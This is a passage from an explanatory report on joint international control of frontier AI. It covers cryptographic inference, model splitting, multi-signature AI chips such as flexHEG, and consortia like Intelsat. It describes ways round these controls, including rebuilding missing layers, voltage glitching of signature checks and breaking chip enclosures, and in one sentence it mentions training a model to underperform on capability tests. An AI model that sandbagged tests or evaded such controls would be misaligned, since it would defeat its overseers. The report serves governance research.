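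The model now has to combine the weight with an input of 5, which Alice and Bob hold as 81 and 24. To add the weight and the input, each adds their own two shares. Alice gets 143, or 43 modulo 100, and Bob gets 69. Together these make 112, or 12, which is the correct sum. Addition takes almost no extra work because they exchange no messages.

Multiplication is harder. The product is (62 + 45) × (81 + 24), which expands into four smaller products. Alice can work out 62 × 81 and Bob can work out 45 × 24, but 62 × 24 and 45 × 81 each need one number from Alice and one from Bob.

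The usual solution is to prepare a random multiplication, called a Beaver triple, in advance. Suppose it is 3 × 8 = 24. Alice and Bob each hold a share of each of the three numbers, but neither knows any of the numbers.

| | Share of 3 | Share of 8 | Share of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 90 | 51 | 70 |
| Bob | 13 | 57 | 54 |

They then multiply 7 by 5 as follows:

1. Each subtracts their share of 3 from their share of the weight and announces the result. Alice announces 72 and Bob 32, which add up to 4 modulo 100. The weight is therefore 4 more than the first random number.
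2. They do the same with the input and the share of 8. Alice announces 30 and Bob 67, which make 97, or −3 modulo 100.
3. The product they want is (3 + 4) × (8 − 3), or 24 + 4 × 8 − 3 × 3 − 12. Alice works this out with her shares and gets 70 + 4 × 51 − 3 × 90 − 12, which leaves 92. Bob leaves out the final 12 and gets 54 + 4 × 57 − 3 × 13, which leaves 43.

Their results add up to 135, or 35. The announcements reveal nothing about 7 and 5, provided the triple was random and the parties never reuse it.

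A large model needs billions of multiplications to produce one word. Software can send many announcements in one message, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. Steps that compare numbers or apply curved functions each need several rounds of messages. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) found in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that these steps account for most of the work, whereas on ordinary computers most of the work is multiplication. Adding parties also slows the process: in tests for *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time per answer from under a second to several seconds, even with no network delay.

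Many of the faster systems get their triples from a dealer who is trusted not to collude with anyone. In the example, the dealer knows that the first random number was 3. If Alice tells the dealer that the announced difference was 4, they can work out that the weight is 7 without Bob. The dealer's position is therefore as sensitive as any keyholder's, and rival governments would struggle to agree on who should fill it.

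### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets one computer do the whole computation without seeing the numbers. As a toy example, suppose a keyholder encrypts numbers by adding a secret 40, so that 7 becomes 47 and 5 becomes 45. A server adds 47 and 45 to get 92 without knowing the secret. The keyholder subtracts 40 twice and gets 12. Real schemes also allow multiplication and are much harder to break.

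Language-model systems mostly use the CKKS encryption scheme, which packs many numbers into one encrypted block and gives slightly approximate results. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) explains that the scheme's main limitation is a fixed budget for multiplications. Each multiplication uses up part of the budget, and when it runs out the computer has to refresh the block, a slow operation called bootstrapping.

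Under homomorphic encryption, control belongs to whoever has the decryption key. In the usual design for language models, which *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) follows, the user has the key. The user sends an encrypted prompt, and the server processes it with unencrypted weights. This keeps the prompt private but leaves the server's owner with the whole model.

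Joint control would need encrypted weights and a key split among the keyholders, so that nobody could read an answer until enough of them helped decrypt it. The speeds that researchers report are for multiplying encrypted numbers by unencrypted ones, which takes less work than multiplying two encrypted numbers, as joint control would require.

The keyholders would also need proof that each block they decrypted came from the approved calculation. An encrypted piece of the model looks just like an encrypted answer, so a dishonest operator could submit a piece of the model in place of an answer.

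### Speeds for language models

*Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported that each multiplication takes more than 24 times as much computing with multi-party computation, and more than 1,000 times as much with homomorphic encryption. It concluded that neither method could train large networks.

Both methods have since improved a great deal. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a two-party system that ran versions of Meta's Llama model. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes running a Llama model under homomorphic encryption. The table gives their times, counting text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

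| System | Model | Hardware | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS (multi-party) | Llama, 7 billion weights | One RTX PRO 6000 chip per party | One pass over 64 tokens | 8.9 seconds |
| FuseFSS (multi-party) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | One RTX PRO 6000 chip per party | One pass over 64 tokens | 10.6 seconds |
| TurboFHE (homomorphic) | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | One RTX PRO 6000 chip | Reading a 128-token prompt | 85.3 seconds |
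| TurboFHE (homomorphic) | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Eight RTX PRO 6000 chips | Reading a 128-token prompt | 21.6 seconds |
| TurboFHE (homomorphic) | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Eight H100 chips | Reading a 128-token prompt | 25.3 seconds |

The eight-chip RTX time is 0.17 seconds per prompt token. Writing an answer is slower because the model produces tokens one at a time, with a new pass for each. The multi-party times also exclude the time spent creating 134 to 160 gigabytes of one-time random material before each pass, which took about five to seven seconds.

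Results vary widely between systems. *MOAI* (2026) lists homomorphic operations that add up to about 24 seconds of chip time per layer for a single token, so one token would take about 13 minutes across the 32 layers of the same 8-billion-weight model. Das and colleagues compared 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 pairs had published results under the same conditions. The times in the table therefore show roughly what is possible, but not which method is better.

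Most of these systems also assume that the parties follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from it. Rival keyholders might cheat, and protecting against cheating makes the calculation even slower.

Training is much further behind. In November 2026, Xie, Zhou and colleagues reported in *VeilTune* what they believe is the first system to adapt a language model with the whole training step inside multi-party computation. They used RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million weights, all public. Training used 32 example sentences and changed only a secret add-on of about 131,000 numbers.

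With one A100 chip per party and a fast local network, each step took about a minute and 25.9 gigabytes of communication per party. The full run of 150 steps took 2.5 hours, or 27.7 hours over a slower, long-distance connection. The resulting model was almost as accurate as one trained the ordinary way. But a frontier model has thousands of times as many weights and trains on far more data.

### Giving each party different layers

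Martic and colleagues proposed model splitting as a cheaper alternative. Alice has the network's first layer and Bob has all the others. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Alice runs the input through her layer.
2. She sends Bob the results, called activations.
3. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the output with the correct answer, and works backwards to find how each of his weights should change.
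4. He sends Alice the gradients, which are numbers showing how changes in her activations would affect the error.
5. Alice uses the gradients to adjust her own layer.

Two parties that each hold some of a trained model's layers need only the forward pass to use it, and the party with the last layer gets the answer. Both do ordinary arithmetic at ordinary speed, and either can stop the model by refusing to take part.

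The weakness is that Alice and Bob each hold actual layers in readable form. If Bob could train a replacement for Alice's layer with little compute, her veto would give her little control. Martic and colleagues call training such a replacement the model completion problem. They assume a strong attacker who has every weight except the missing ones, and either the full training data or a simulator of the training environment.

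They measure the hardness of completion as the expected cost of retraining divided by the cost of the original training, using the fastest retraining method available:

hardness(α) = the minimum, over retraining methods, of the expected value of C′(α) / C(α)

Here C(α) is the number of steps the original training took to reach a given level of performance, and C′(α) is the number the attacker needs to reach it. The level α runs from 0, for an untrained model, to 1, for the original model at its best. If the original needed 100,000 steps and the attacker needs 40,000, the hardness is 0.4. The hardness can't exceed 1, because the attacker can always train from scratch.

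### What the experiments found

Martic and colleagues trained several networks, replaced part of each with untrained weights, and trained the network again. They either retrained every weight or froze the surviving layers and trained only the replaced part. The networks included two for image recognition, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three reinforcement-learning agents, A3C, Rainbow and IMPALA, which learned by trial and error in video games and 3D simulations.

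The table gives the average amount of retraining needed for a selection of layers, using whichever of the two retraining methods needed less. The last column is for α = 0.5, halfway from the untrained model's performance to the original's best. Each percentage is of the amount of training the original needed to reach the same level.

| Network | Missing part | Weights missing | Cost of full recovery | Cost of getting halfway |
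|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | First layer | 34,944 | 59% | 18% |
| AlexNet | Second fully connected layer | 16,781,312 | 41% | 7% |
| ResNet50 | First layer | 9,536 | 35% | 2% |
| ResNet50 | First block of last section | 6,039,552 | 37% | 9% |
| A3C | First layer | 8,192 | 68% | 45% |
| A3C | Fully connected layer | 1,179,648 | 34% | 13% |
| Rainbow, past experience kept | First layer | 8,192 | 51% | 33% |
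| Rainbow, past experience erased | First layer | 8,192 | 71% | 58% |
| IMPALA | First layer | 432 | 46% | 46% |
| IMPALA | Fully connected layer | 3,538,944 | 52% | 47% |

How hard a missing layer was to replace depended more on its location than its size. A3C's first layer has less than 1% as many weights as its large fully connected layer, but took twice as much training to replace. Making AlexNet's layers 50% wider or narrower made no significant difference.

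The agents were generally harder to complete than the image networks. An agent missing a layer plays too badly to produce the skilled play it needs to learn from. Giving Rainbow a store of its earlier games reduced the training needed for full recovery from 71% to 51%. A keyholder in a split agent should therefore guard the agent's training records as well as its weights.

Partial recovery, which may well be enough for an attacker, often took little compute. ResNet50 regained 90% of its original improvement with between 2% and 15% of the original compute, depending on which part was missing.

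All these figures are upper bounds, because someone may find a faster way to retrain. The AlexNet average for the first layer is also unreliable, since two of the three runs needed only 38% and 39%, while the third never recovered faster than training from scratch.

The timing of cuts to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, may explain the figures for full recovery better than the missing layers do. AlexNet needed about 40% of the original training for almost every layer, and ResNet50 needed about 35%. If the original runs peaked near their end, these figures correspond to roughly 48,000 and 21,000 steps, shortly after the retraining schedules cut the learning rate at 45,000 and 20,000 steps. An attacker who made those cuts earlier might finish sooner.

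The experiments also left out the stream of activations that Bob would receive from Alice. If he knows the inputs, he can train a new layer to reproduce her activations directly. Xie and colleagues tested a similar attack on systems that protect a secret add-on but reveal intermediate results. After seeing the activations for 32 examples, the attacker built a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. A small add-on to a public model is much easier to copy than a whole layer, but the result suggests that the effort of retraining without activations overstates the protection when they are visible.

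### Missing layers in language models

Later research on language models has mostly made model splitting look like a weaker safeguard. Engineers have methods for repairing a model after they remove layers to make it cheaper to run, or after a computer fails during training and layers are lost. The same methods would help an attacker who holds only part of a model.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, deleted blocks of layers while training Llama-style models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. They replaced each lost block with a weighted average of its two neighbours and continued training. At moderate failure rates, this was faster overall than keeping backups. It worked because neighbouring layers have partly overlapping functions. The method failed for the first and last blocks, which have only one neighbour and more specialised functions.

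Some repairs need no further training. In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) calculate a single linear operation that makes up for much of what the removed layers did. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) describes a similar method that needs only 128 short passages of text, though it can't repair a gap that starts at the first layer. Both methods use activations from the intact model. An outside thief may not have these, but a party to a split model receives activations during normal operation.

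Removing more layers makes recovery harder. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that, after brief extra training, it hardly mattered which quarter of the model's layers had been removed. With half the layers removed, performance was much lower and the choice of layers mattered a lot.

Dividing the weights inside every layer would probably be worse than dividing the layers. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-weight Llama model recovered nearly all its accuracy after losing half the weights within its layers. The researchers removed the least useful weights, so an arbitrary half would be harder to replace, but holding half the weights is still a poor basis for a veto.

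The parties to a split language model therefore wouldn't have equal vetoes. If five states each held a fifth of the layers, the state with the middle block would be the easiest to replace. Each party should hold a large share, and the parties with the most reason to fear exclusion should hold the first and last layers.

### Blocks that stop fitting together

A party could also collect the missing layers over time, for example by leaving a project and rejoining under another name. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) presents a defense against this that repeatedly changes the blocks without changing what the whole model does.

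Suppose one block multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The system doubles the first number and halves the second to get 12 and 2.5. Later it multiplies the first by 4 and divides the second by 4 to get 48 and 0.625. Each pair still multiplies by 30, but someone who combines the old 12 with the new 0.625 multiplies by 7.5 instead. The real system does this with large random matrices.

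In tests by Long and colleagues on a single machine, making a change every 30 seconds slowed a 1-billion-weight Llama model by about 3%. When they stitched together blocks from different times, repairing the model took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch. The computing they used for the repair is also an upper bound on what an attacker would need. The design assumes that most participants are honest. If the holders of all the blocks pooled them at the same moment, the blocks would fit together.

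The system also stores copies of each block with several participants, so that one can drop out without stopping the model. This makes it reliable but means that no single participant has a veto. Long and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could be hard to inspect or shut down if someone used it to run a harmful service.

### What is practical at the frontier

Das and colleagues found that the largest model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. They projected what running larger models would require with existing methods. The table uses their figures for a model with 405 billion weights, which is smaller than the largest models in use.

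| Method | What stops one party from continuing alone | Time per token | Data exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation, including hybrids | Its shares reveal nothing without the others' shares | 6 minutes to 13 hours | 43 to 188 gigabytes |
| Homomorphic encryption | It can't decrypt the weights or the answers | 44 minutes to 23 hours | Mainly encrypted prompts and answers |
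| Model splitting | It would have to rebuild the missing layers | Ordinary speed plus network delay | About 33 kilobytes at each boundary |

The six-minute figure does not account for the 4.9 terabytes of prepared material that each token requires. Even at six minutes per token, a 1,000-token answer would take more than four days. Neither cryptographic method is practical for running a frontier model today, and training one is even less practical. The methods could be useful for a much smaller model that handles a few important decisions, where a wait of ten seconds or a minute is acceptable.

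The figure for model splitting assumes a network like Llama 3.1, which passes 16,384 numbers per token from one layer to the next, at two bytes each. Developers already split large models across many chips this way. Distance is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to make a round trip between two countries, the system can't generate a single answer faster than 20 tokens a second, though it can work on many answers at once.

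Model splitting is therefore fast enough for a frontier model, but nobody has shown that it is secure enough for one. All the tests used far smaller models, and a better repair method could lower the cost of an attack at any time. A veto that depends on retraining costs is also weakest against the richest keyholder.

As with threshold keys, the parties would still have to check requests before the calculation starts. Otherwise, someone who handles random shares, encrypted blocks or middle-layer activations could help with a request they would have refused if they had seen it.

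For now, model splitting may be most useful as a second barrier behind enclaves. If each party ran its own layers in an enclave on its own premises, someone who broke into one enclave would get only part of the model.

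## AI chips that need several signatures to run

Threshold keys and split models protect only one set of weights, so a keyholder can get around them by training a similar model elsewhere. A control built into AI chips would cover every model that ran on those chips. Researchers have proposed chips that would not run large jobs, or would not run at all, without signatures from a set number of keyholders.

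### Why chips are a point of control

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations, each a single addition or multiplication, and one AI chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. One chip would take about 3,200 years. To finish in a month, a developer would need about 39,000 chips, along with the buildings, power and cooling to run them.

Few companies can supply chips in the numbers that frontier developers need. Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If these companies built a control into their chips, it would eventually reach most frontier developers, but not a country that made its own chips without the control, as China could.

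### How flexHEG would work

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple describe a design called flexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a small second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which would check the work against a signed ruleset. If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wiped the secret keys and could destroy the AI chip.

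Suppose the ruleset limits every model to 10²⁶ operations unless three of five named states have signed a permission for a larger run. A training run would go roughly as follows:

1. The operator lists the chips that will take part. Their guarantee processors exchange encryption keys, so that only the listed chips can read one another's data.
2. Each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations and attaches a signed receipt to every intermediate result.
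3. The receipts add up as the results move between chips. If three groups of chips have contributed 4, 3 and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total so far is 9 × 10²⁵.
4. When the next step would take the total past 10²⁶, the guarantee processors look for a permission that names this run and carries three valid signatures. Without one, they block the step.
5. If the run finishes within the limit, the guarantee processors can sign a certificate saying so, without revealing the exact total or anything else about the model. They can also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can load them.

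The guarantee processor has to be on the only route into the AI chip, because an owner could feed false readings to a monitor outside that route. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests replacing the network card, which already carries the traffic between servers. A replacement card could fit existing machines, and it wouldn't require the chip's designer to reveal how the chip works.

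The states could change the ruleset by sending every chip a file containing the new rules, a version number and the states' signatures. The guarantee processor would store the public keys of the five states and a threshold of, say, three. It would check each signature against the file and reject the file if fewer than three different states had validly signed it. Changing even one character after signing would invalidate every signature. The processor would also reject a file with an old version number, so that nobody could bring back a looser ruleset. People would still have to decide which states should sign and how long a ruleset should last.

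### Licences, off-switches and cluster limits

Simpler designs would give keyholders some of the same power without detailed inspection of the work. One is an operating licence, a signed permission that expires. It could cover all use of a chip or only certain jobs, such as very large training runs.

Licences are designed to expire because a chip's owner controls its network connection. If a regulator sent the chip an order to stop, the owner could unplug the network cable and keep using the chip. A chip that needs a new licence every month would stop working when its current licence expired, even if the owner had disconnected it. A licence could require a signature from any one government, from a majority or from all of them.

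Chipmakers might be able to add licences to existing chips by rewriting their firmware, the low-level software inside them. But an attacker can sometimes make a chip accept a false signature by disturbing its voltage at the exact moment of the check.

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip, each of which would check licences independently. An attacker who defeated one block would still have to defeat the others. Each licence has to include a new random number from the chip, so the owner can't reuse an old one. The blocks need only standard circuits, but manufacturers would have to design them into new chips. The blocks don't check what the chip is computing, so a licensed chip can run any workload. Several states could still share control over whether a chip runs by approving each licence with a threshold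 signature.

Limits on connections would stop chips from joining large clusters. A guarantee processor would give its encryption key only to approved chips, so no other chip could read its data. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of 64 chips would take about 50 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The chips would also have to limit how much data left the cluster, or a developer could join many small clusters into a large one. A small cluster can still run a powerful model that is already trained, so this limit restricts training much more than deployment.

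| Design | Who signs | What the chip blocks | What happens when signatures stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG ruleset | Anyone from the owner alone to a group of states | Work that breaks the rules | The ruleset may expire, and the chip then stops or allows only basic work |
| Operating licence | A regulator or a set number of governments | All work, or only certain jobs | The chip blocks that work once the licence expires |
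| Embedded off-switch | Whoever holds the licensing key or shares of it | All work | The chip stops once it needs a new licence |
| Cluster limit | Whoever approves connections, or nobody if the limit is fixed | Connections outside the approved group | Existing clusters continue until any time limit, and no new ones can form |

The last column matters most in a deadlock. If every chip needed a licence from three of five states, three states that refused to sign could shut down hospitals' computers along with everyone else's. The flexHEG designers suggest a baseline ruleset that always allows some work, such as computing on small clusters or running a known model with its safeguards in place. Owners would have little reason to accept a stricter baseline later, so any loophole in the original might be permanent.

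### Verifying compliance or enforcing a ruleset

FlexHEG chips could also let their owners run anything and only provide proof of what they ran. Suppose five states agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under a verification agreement, a state could break the limit on its own chips, but it couldn't produce certificates showing it had complied.

Proving that no secret run took place is harder. A state could do this by accounting for all its computing capacity. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a month, and the receipts show 93 units of permitted work and 7 of idle time, those chips had no capacity left for a forbidden run. This works only if the other states know about all the chips.

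Chips that enforced the ruleset would not execute a forbidden run, which would stop even terrorists and others whom punishment doesn't deter. A powerful state couldn't easily leave the agreement overnight, but if it could make chips, it could leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones.

Only enforcement gives the keyholders a veto. With verification alone, they would get evidence of a violation and have to respond with sanctions or other pressure. But enforcement also gives whoever signs the rules an easy way to control other people's computers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that states may see this as a threat to their sovereignty, and that a binding ruleset could be less stable than verification.

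Verification requires less hardware protection than enforcement. For verification, an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough if inspectors will look at it later. For enforcement, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules.

The designers also describe a compromise in which owners voluntarily lock their chips to a rule for a fixed period and can't undo the lock early. Two rival states could take turns, each locking a small share of its chips after checking that the other had done the same, so that neither would have given up much if the other stopped.

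### Counting operations and judging purpose

A chip can count multiplications without any information about the user, but it can't determine the purpose of a calculation, which depends on what people do with the answer after it leaves the chip. For example, a model searching a computer system for security flaws performs the same calculation whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

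A guarantee processor could check other technical facts, such as which data went into training or whether a required safety filter was on. It could also test the model regularly during training and stop the training if the model became too capable. But a developer might train the model to do badly on the tests, and the flexHEG designers call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

Even if every receipt is accurate, a developer could get around the limit by training ten networks separately, each just under it, and using an ordinary computer to send each question to the most suitable one. The combined system would have used almost ten times the limit. The designers expect such a system to be less capable than one large network that used the same total. They suggest setting the limit lower to compensate and having developers report their training runs, so that regulators could notice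 ten similar ones.

A given number of operations can also produce a more capable model as training methods improve, so the keyholders would have to keep lowering the limit. A minority large enough to block updates could prevent this.

### Breaking the enclosure

The owner of a chip can spend months tampering with it undisturbed, and a state can use the best laboratory equipment to do so. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at an unknown cost per device. In April 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, and none of them was an AI chip.

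AI chips are harder to seal. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the enclosure, and any opening is a possible way in for an attacker. The enclosure also has to react quickly to tampering. The designers consider capacitors that would burn out the chip with a surge of voltage, tiny built-in switches that would permanently change its circuits, and a layer of reactive material that would melt parts of it.

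Their main answer is that a frontier developer would have to break many enclosures without anyone noticing. If each of 39,000 chips had its own enclosure and a team needed a day to break each one, one team would need 107 years and a hundred teams just over a year. Sealing 72 chips together in one rack would make cooling and installation easier, but would leave only 542 enclosures to break. The argument also assumes that every enclosure takes about as much work as the first. It would fail if someone found a software flaw that worked on all of them, or a physical attack as cheap as the recent ones on server enclaves.

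### Hidden flaws and rival suppliers

Whoever designs the guarantee processor could build in a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie point to suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend publishing the design and having experts from rival states justify each design choice to one another, since a planted flaw would be hard to explain. Inspectors could also dismantle randomly selected finished chips to check that they match the design. Enclosures would be harder to check than code, because engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program is correct but have no comparable method for a physical barrier.

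If two rival blocs couldn't agree on one design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. The part that compares the outputs would also need protection, so each bloc could build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the device if they believed the blocs wouldn't collude. Aarne and Petrie think the added expense would be bearable if, for example, security costs rose from 5% to 10% of a chip's price.

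This arrangement is a 2-of-2 threshold, so each bloc could also stop the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges the risk of sabotage and suggests using three processors, with any two able to outvote the third. But rival blocs might struggle to agree on a third supplier, which could side with either of them.

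Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a strong reason to build them well. Aarne and Petrie advise against exchanging guarantee processors in the same way, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict the other's chips.

### Chips already sold and secret data centres

Introducing chips that need several signatures would leave the chips companies already own unrestricted. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* relies partly on waiting for these older chips to become obsolete. Computing capacity has grown so fast that, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI, a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. That period would lengthen if growth slowed. In the meantime, states could register the older chips and keep them in known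 data centres, and owners could fit some of them with new network cards or seals.

A state might also build a secret data centre. Under the proposed scheme, an international body would monitor the factories that make AI chips and keep a register of the chips. National intelligence agencies would look for missing chips and unexplained buildings, and whistleblowers would have a financial incentive to come forward.

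Such a register would have to work better than current export controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China.

The designers accept that some chips will always fall outside the scheme, and claim only that flexHEG could govern the models that need the most computing. That answer is fair for large training runs but much weaker for someone running a stolen model.

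### Abuse by governments

A system that can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a newspaper or a political opponent from using AI. Operating licences are the most open to this abuse, because the authority can refuse one user and approve everyone else. Location rules have a similar weakness. If a chip has to contact a trusted computer to prove where it is, whoever runs that computer can disable the chip by not answering.

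*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* admits that a worldwide system of rules for AI chips would have "significant potential for abuse". Its main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, so that no single state can use the rules for its own political ends. Chips could hide their identity when they check their location, and could accept an answer from any of several states. The baseline ruleset would protect small users. States could also choose to use the system only for verification, which the designers say would give them no new power to coerce.

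Requiring several signatures to run AI chips restrains a government whose aims the other signatories don't share. It does little when all the signatories want the same thing, such as keeping out new competitors or helping one another monitor dissidents. Countries that aren't signatories would have to accept whatever the signatories agreed.

Dalrymple's original idea went further by having the first ruleset permanently forbid certain later rules, including any that forced chips to report on their owners. The joint proposal describes this as probably infeasible in early versions, because engineers would have to define the forbidden rules precisely and build that definition into software that nobody could ever correct.

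### Cost

The designers have published targets for the extra cost but no tested price. Their rough guess is that developers would accept a 1–2% increase in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if leaders at the highest level strongly supported the system. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that encrypting the fast links between Nvidia H100 chips would use the equivalent of about 3% of a chip's computing power. Encrypting all the traffic between a chip and its memory would use about 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the sealed enclosure. The enclosure could also make repairs more expensive. Technicians shouldn't open it to replace one failed chip, so owners would have to install spare chips or replace the whole unit.

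### What exists in December 2026

Chipmakers already sell AI chips with encryption and attestation, but no chip on sale is known to need signatures from several independent parties to run. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025 measured a chip's power use, which can help identify the type of work the chip is doing. The prototype couldn't enforce a detailed set of rules.

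Location checks are closer to wide use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

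The time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler can't make the chip seem closer than it is, because a reply can be delayed but not sped up. However, a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine reply from the approved place.

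Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia had given no start date for its location verification tool and, citing the research centre CSET, put the tool's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to show which country most chips are in, but the tool doesn't show what work they do.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be a signal that verifies location, but "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would also satisfy the bill. Rehman,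 who has no legal training, objects that owners could move chips before an inspection they expected. The objection is sound, though the department could make the inspections random.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions, but the company's announcement later that month makes his account more believable.

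On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reported the next day that the final text was still to come. Two other measures would be added with it. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block export licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. China had objected in July, when lawmakers moved to add the three measures to the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

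None of these measures would create joint control over how anyone uses AI chips. Congress can veto a sale by blocking its licence, but that power ends once the buyer has the chip. The Chip Security Act would apply to chips abroad but not to those in American data centres, so it would give other countries no assurance about what the United States was doing. It could still fund some useful groundwork, such as chips whose identity can be reliably verified.

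*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that the full system would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start active work. That includes one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, plus the time needed for older chips to become obsolete. If manufacturers started in December 2026, chips with the new hardware would replace older ones in frontier development between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The designers had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. New firmware and replacement network cards could arrive sooner, but they would be easier to defeat.

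## International consortia with a veto over AI development

If AI chips check for several signatures, someone has to decide whose signatures count. One option is a consortium, an organisation that several states own and govern by vote. States have formed consortia to launch satellites, enrich uranium and study particles, and people who design AI consortia borrow heavily from these examples.

### Intelsat

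Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states founded it in 1964, and each had votes in proportion to its expected use of the network. The United States made the most international telephone calls, so it began with 60.1% of the votes.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat's rules limited the American majority. The United States was guaranteed at least 50.5% of the votes, so it could block any decision. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed at least 12.5% from other members, including some from Europe. For certain subjects, including budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so if all three sided with the Americans,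 the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it forever.

COMSAT, an American company set up under a 1962 law, managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites. Members had free access to the resulting inventions and technical data, although American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to learn from military satellite programmes.

Intelsat's network reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had promised to renegotiate later in order to get a quick agreement on good terms. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and moved management away from COMSAT. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after cables and rival satellites had taken much of its business.

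Intelsat shows that a dominant state will sometimes accept limits in return for partners. It offers less evidence about whether the partners could have stopped the United States from doing something it badly wanted, because most decisions were unanimous and the voting rules were seldom tested.

### Urenco and Eurodif

Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at higher enrichment, a bomb. A consortium that enriches uranium has to control who learns the technology as well as who gets the product.

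Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium together, through a company called Urenco. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the company and must decide unanimously, so any of them can veto an export or a transfer of technology. In the late 1970s the Netherlands delayed a contract to supply Brazil by objecting to it, but eventually agreed.

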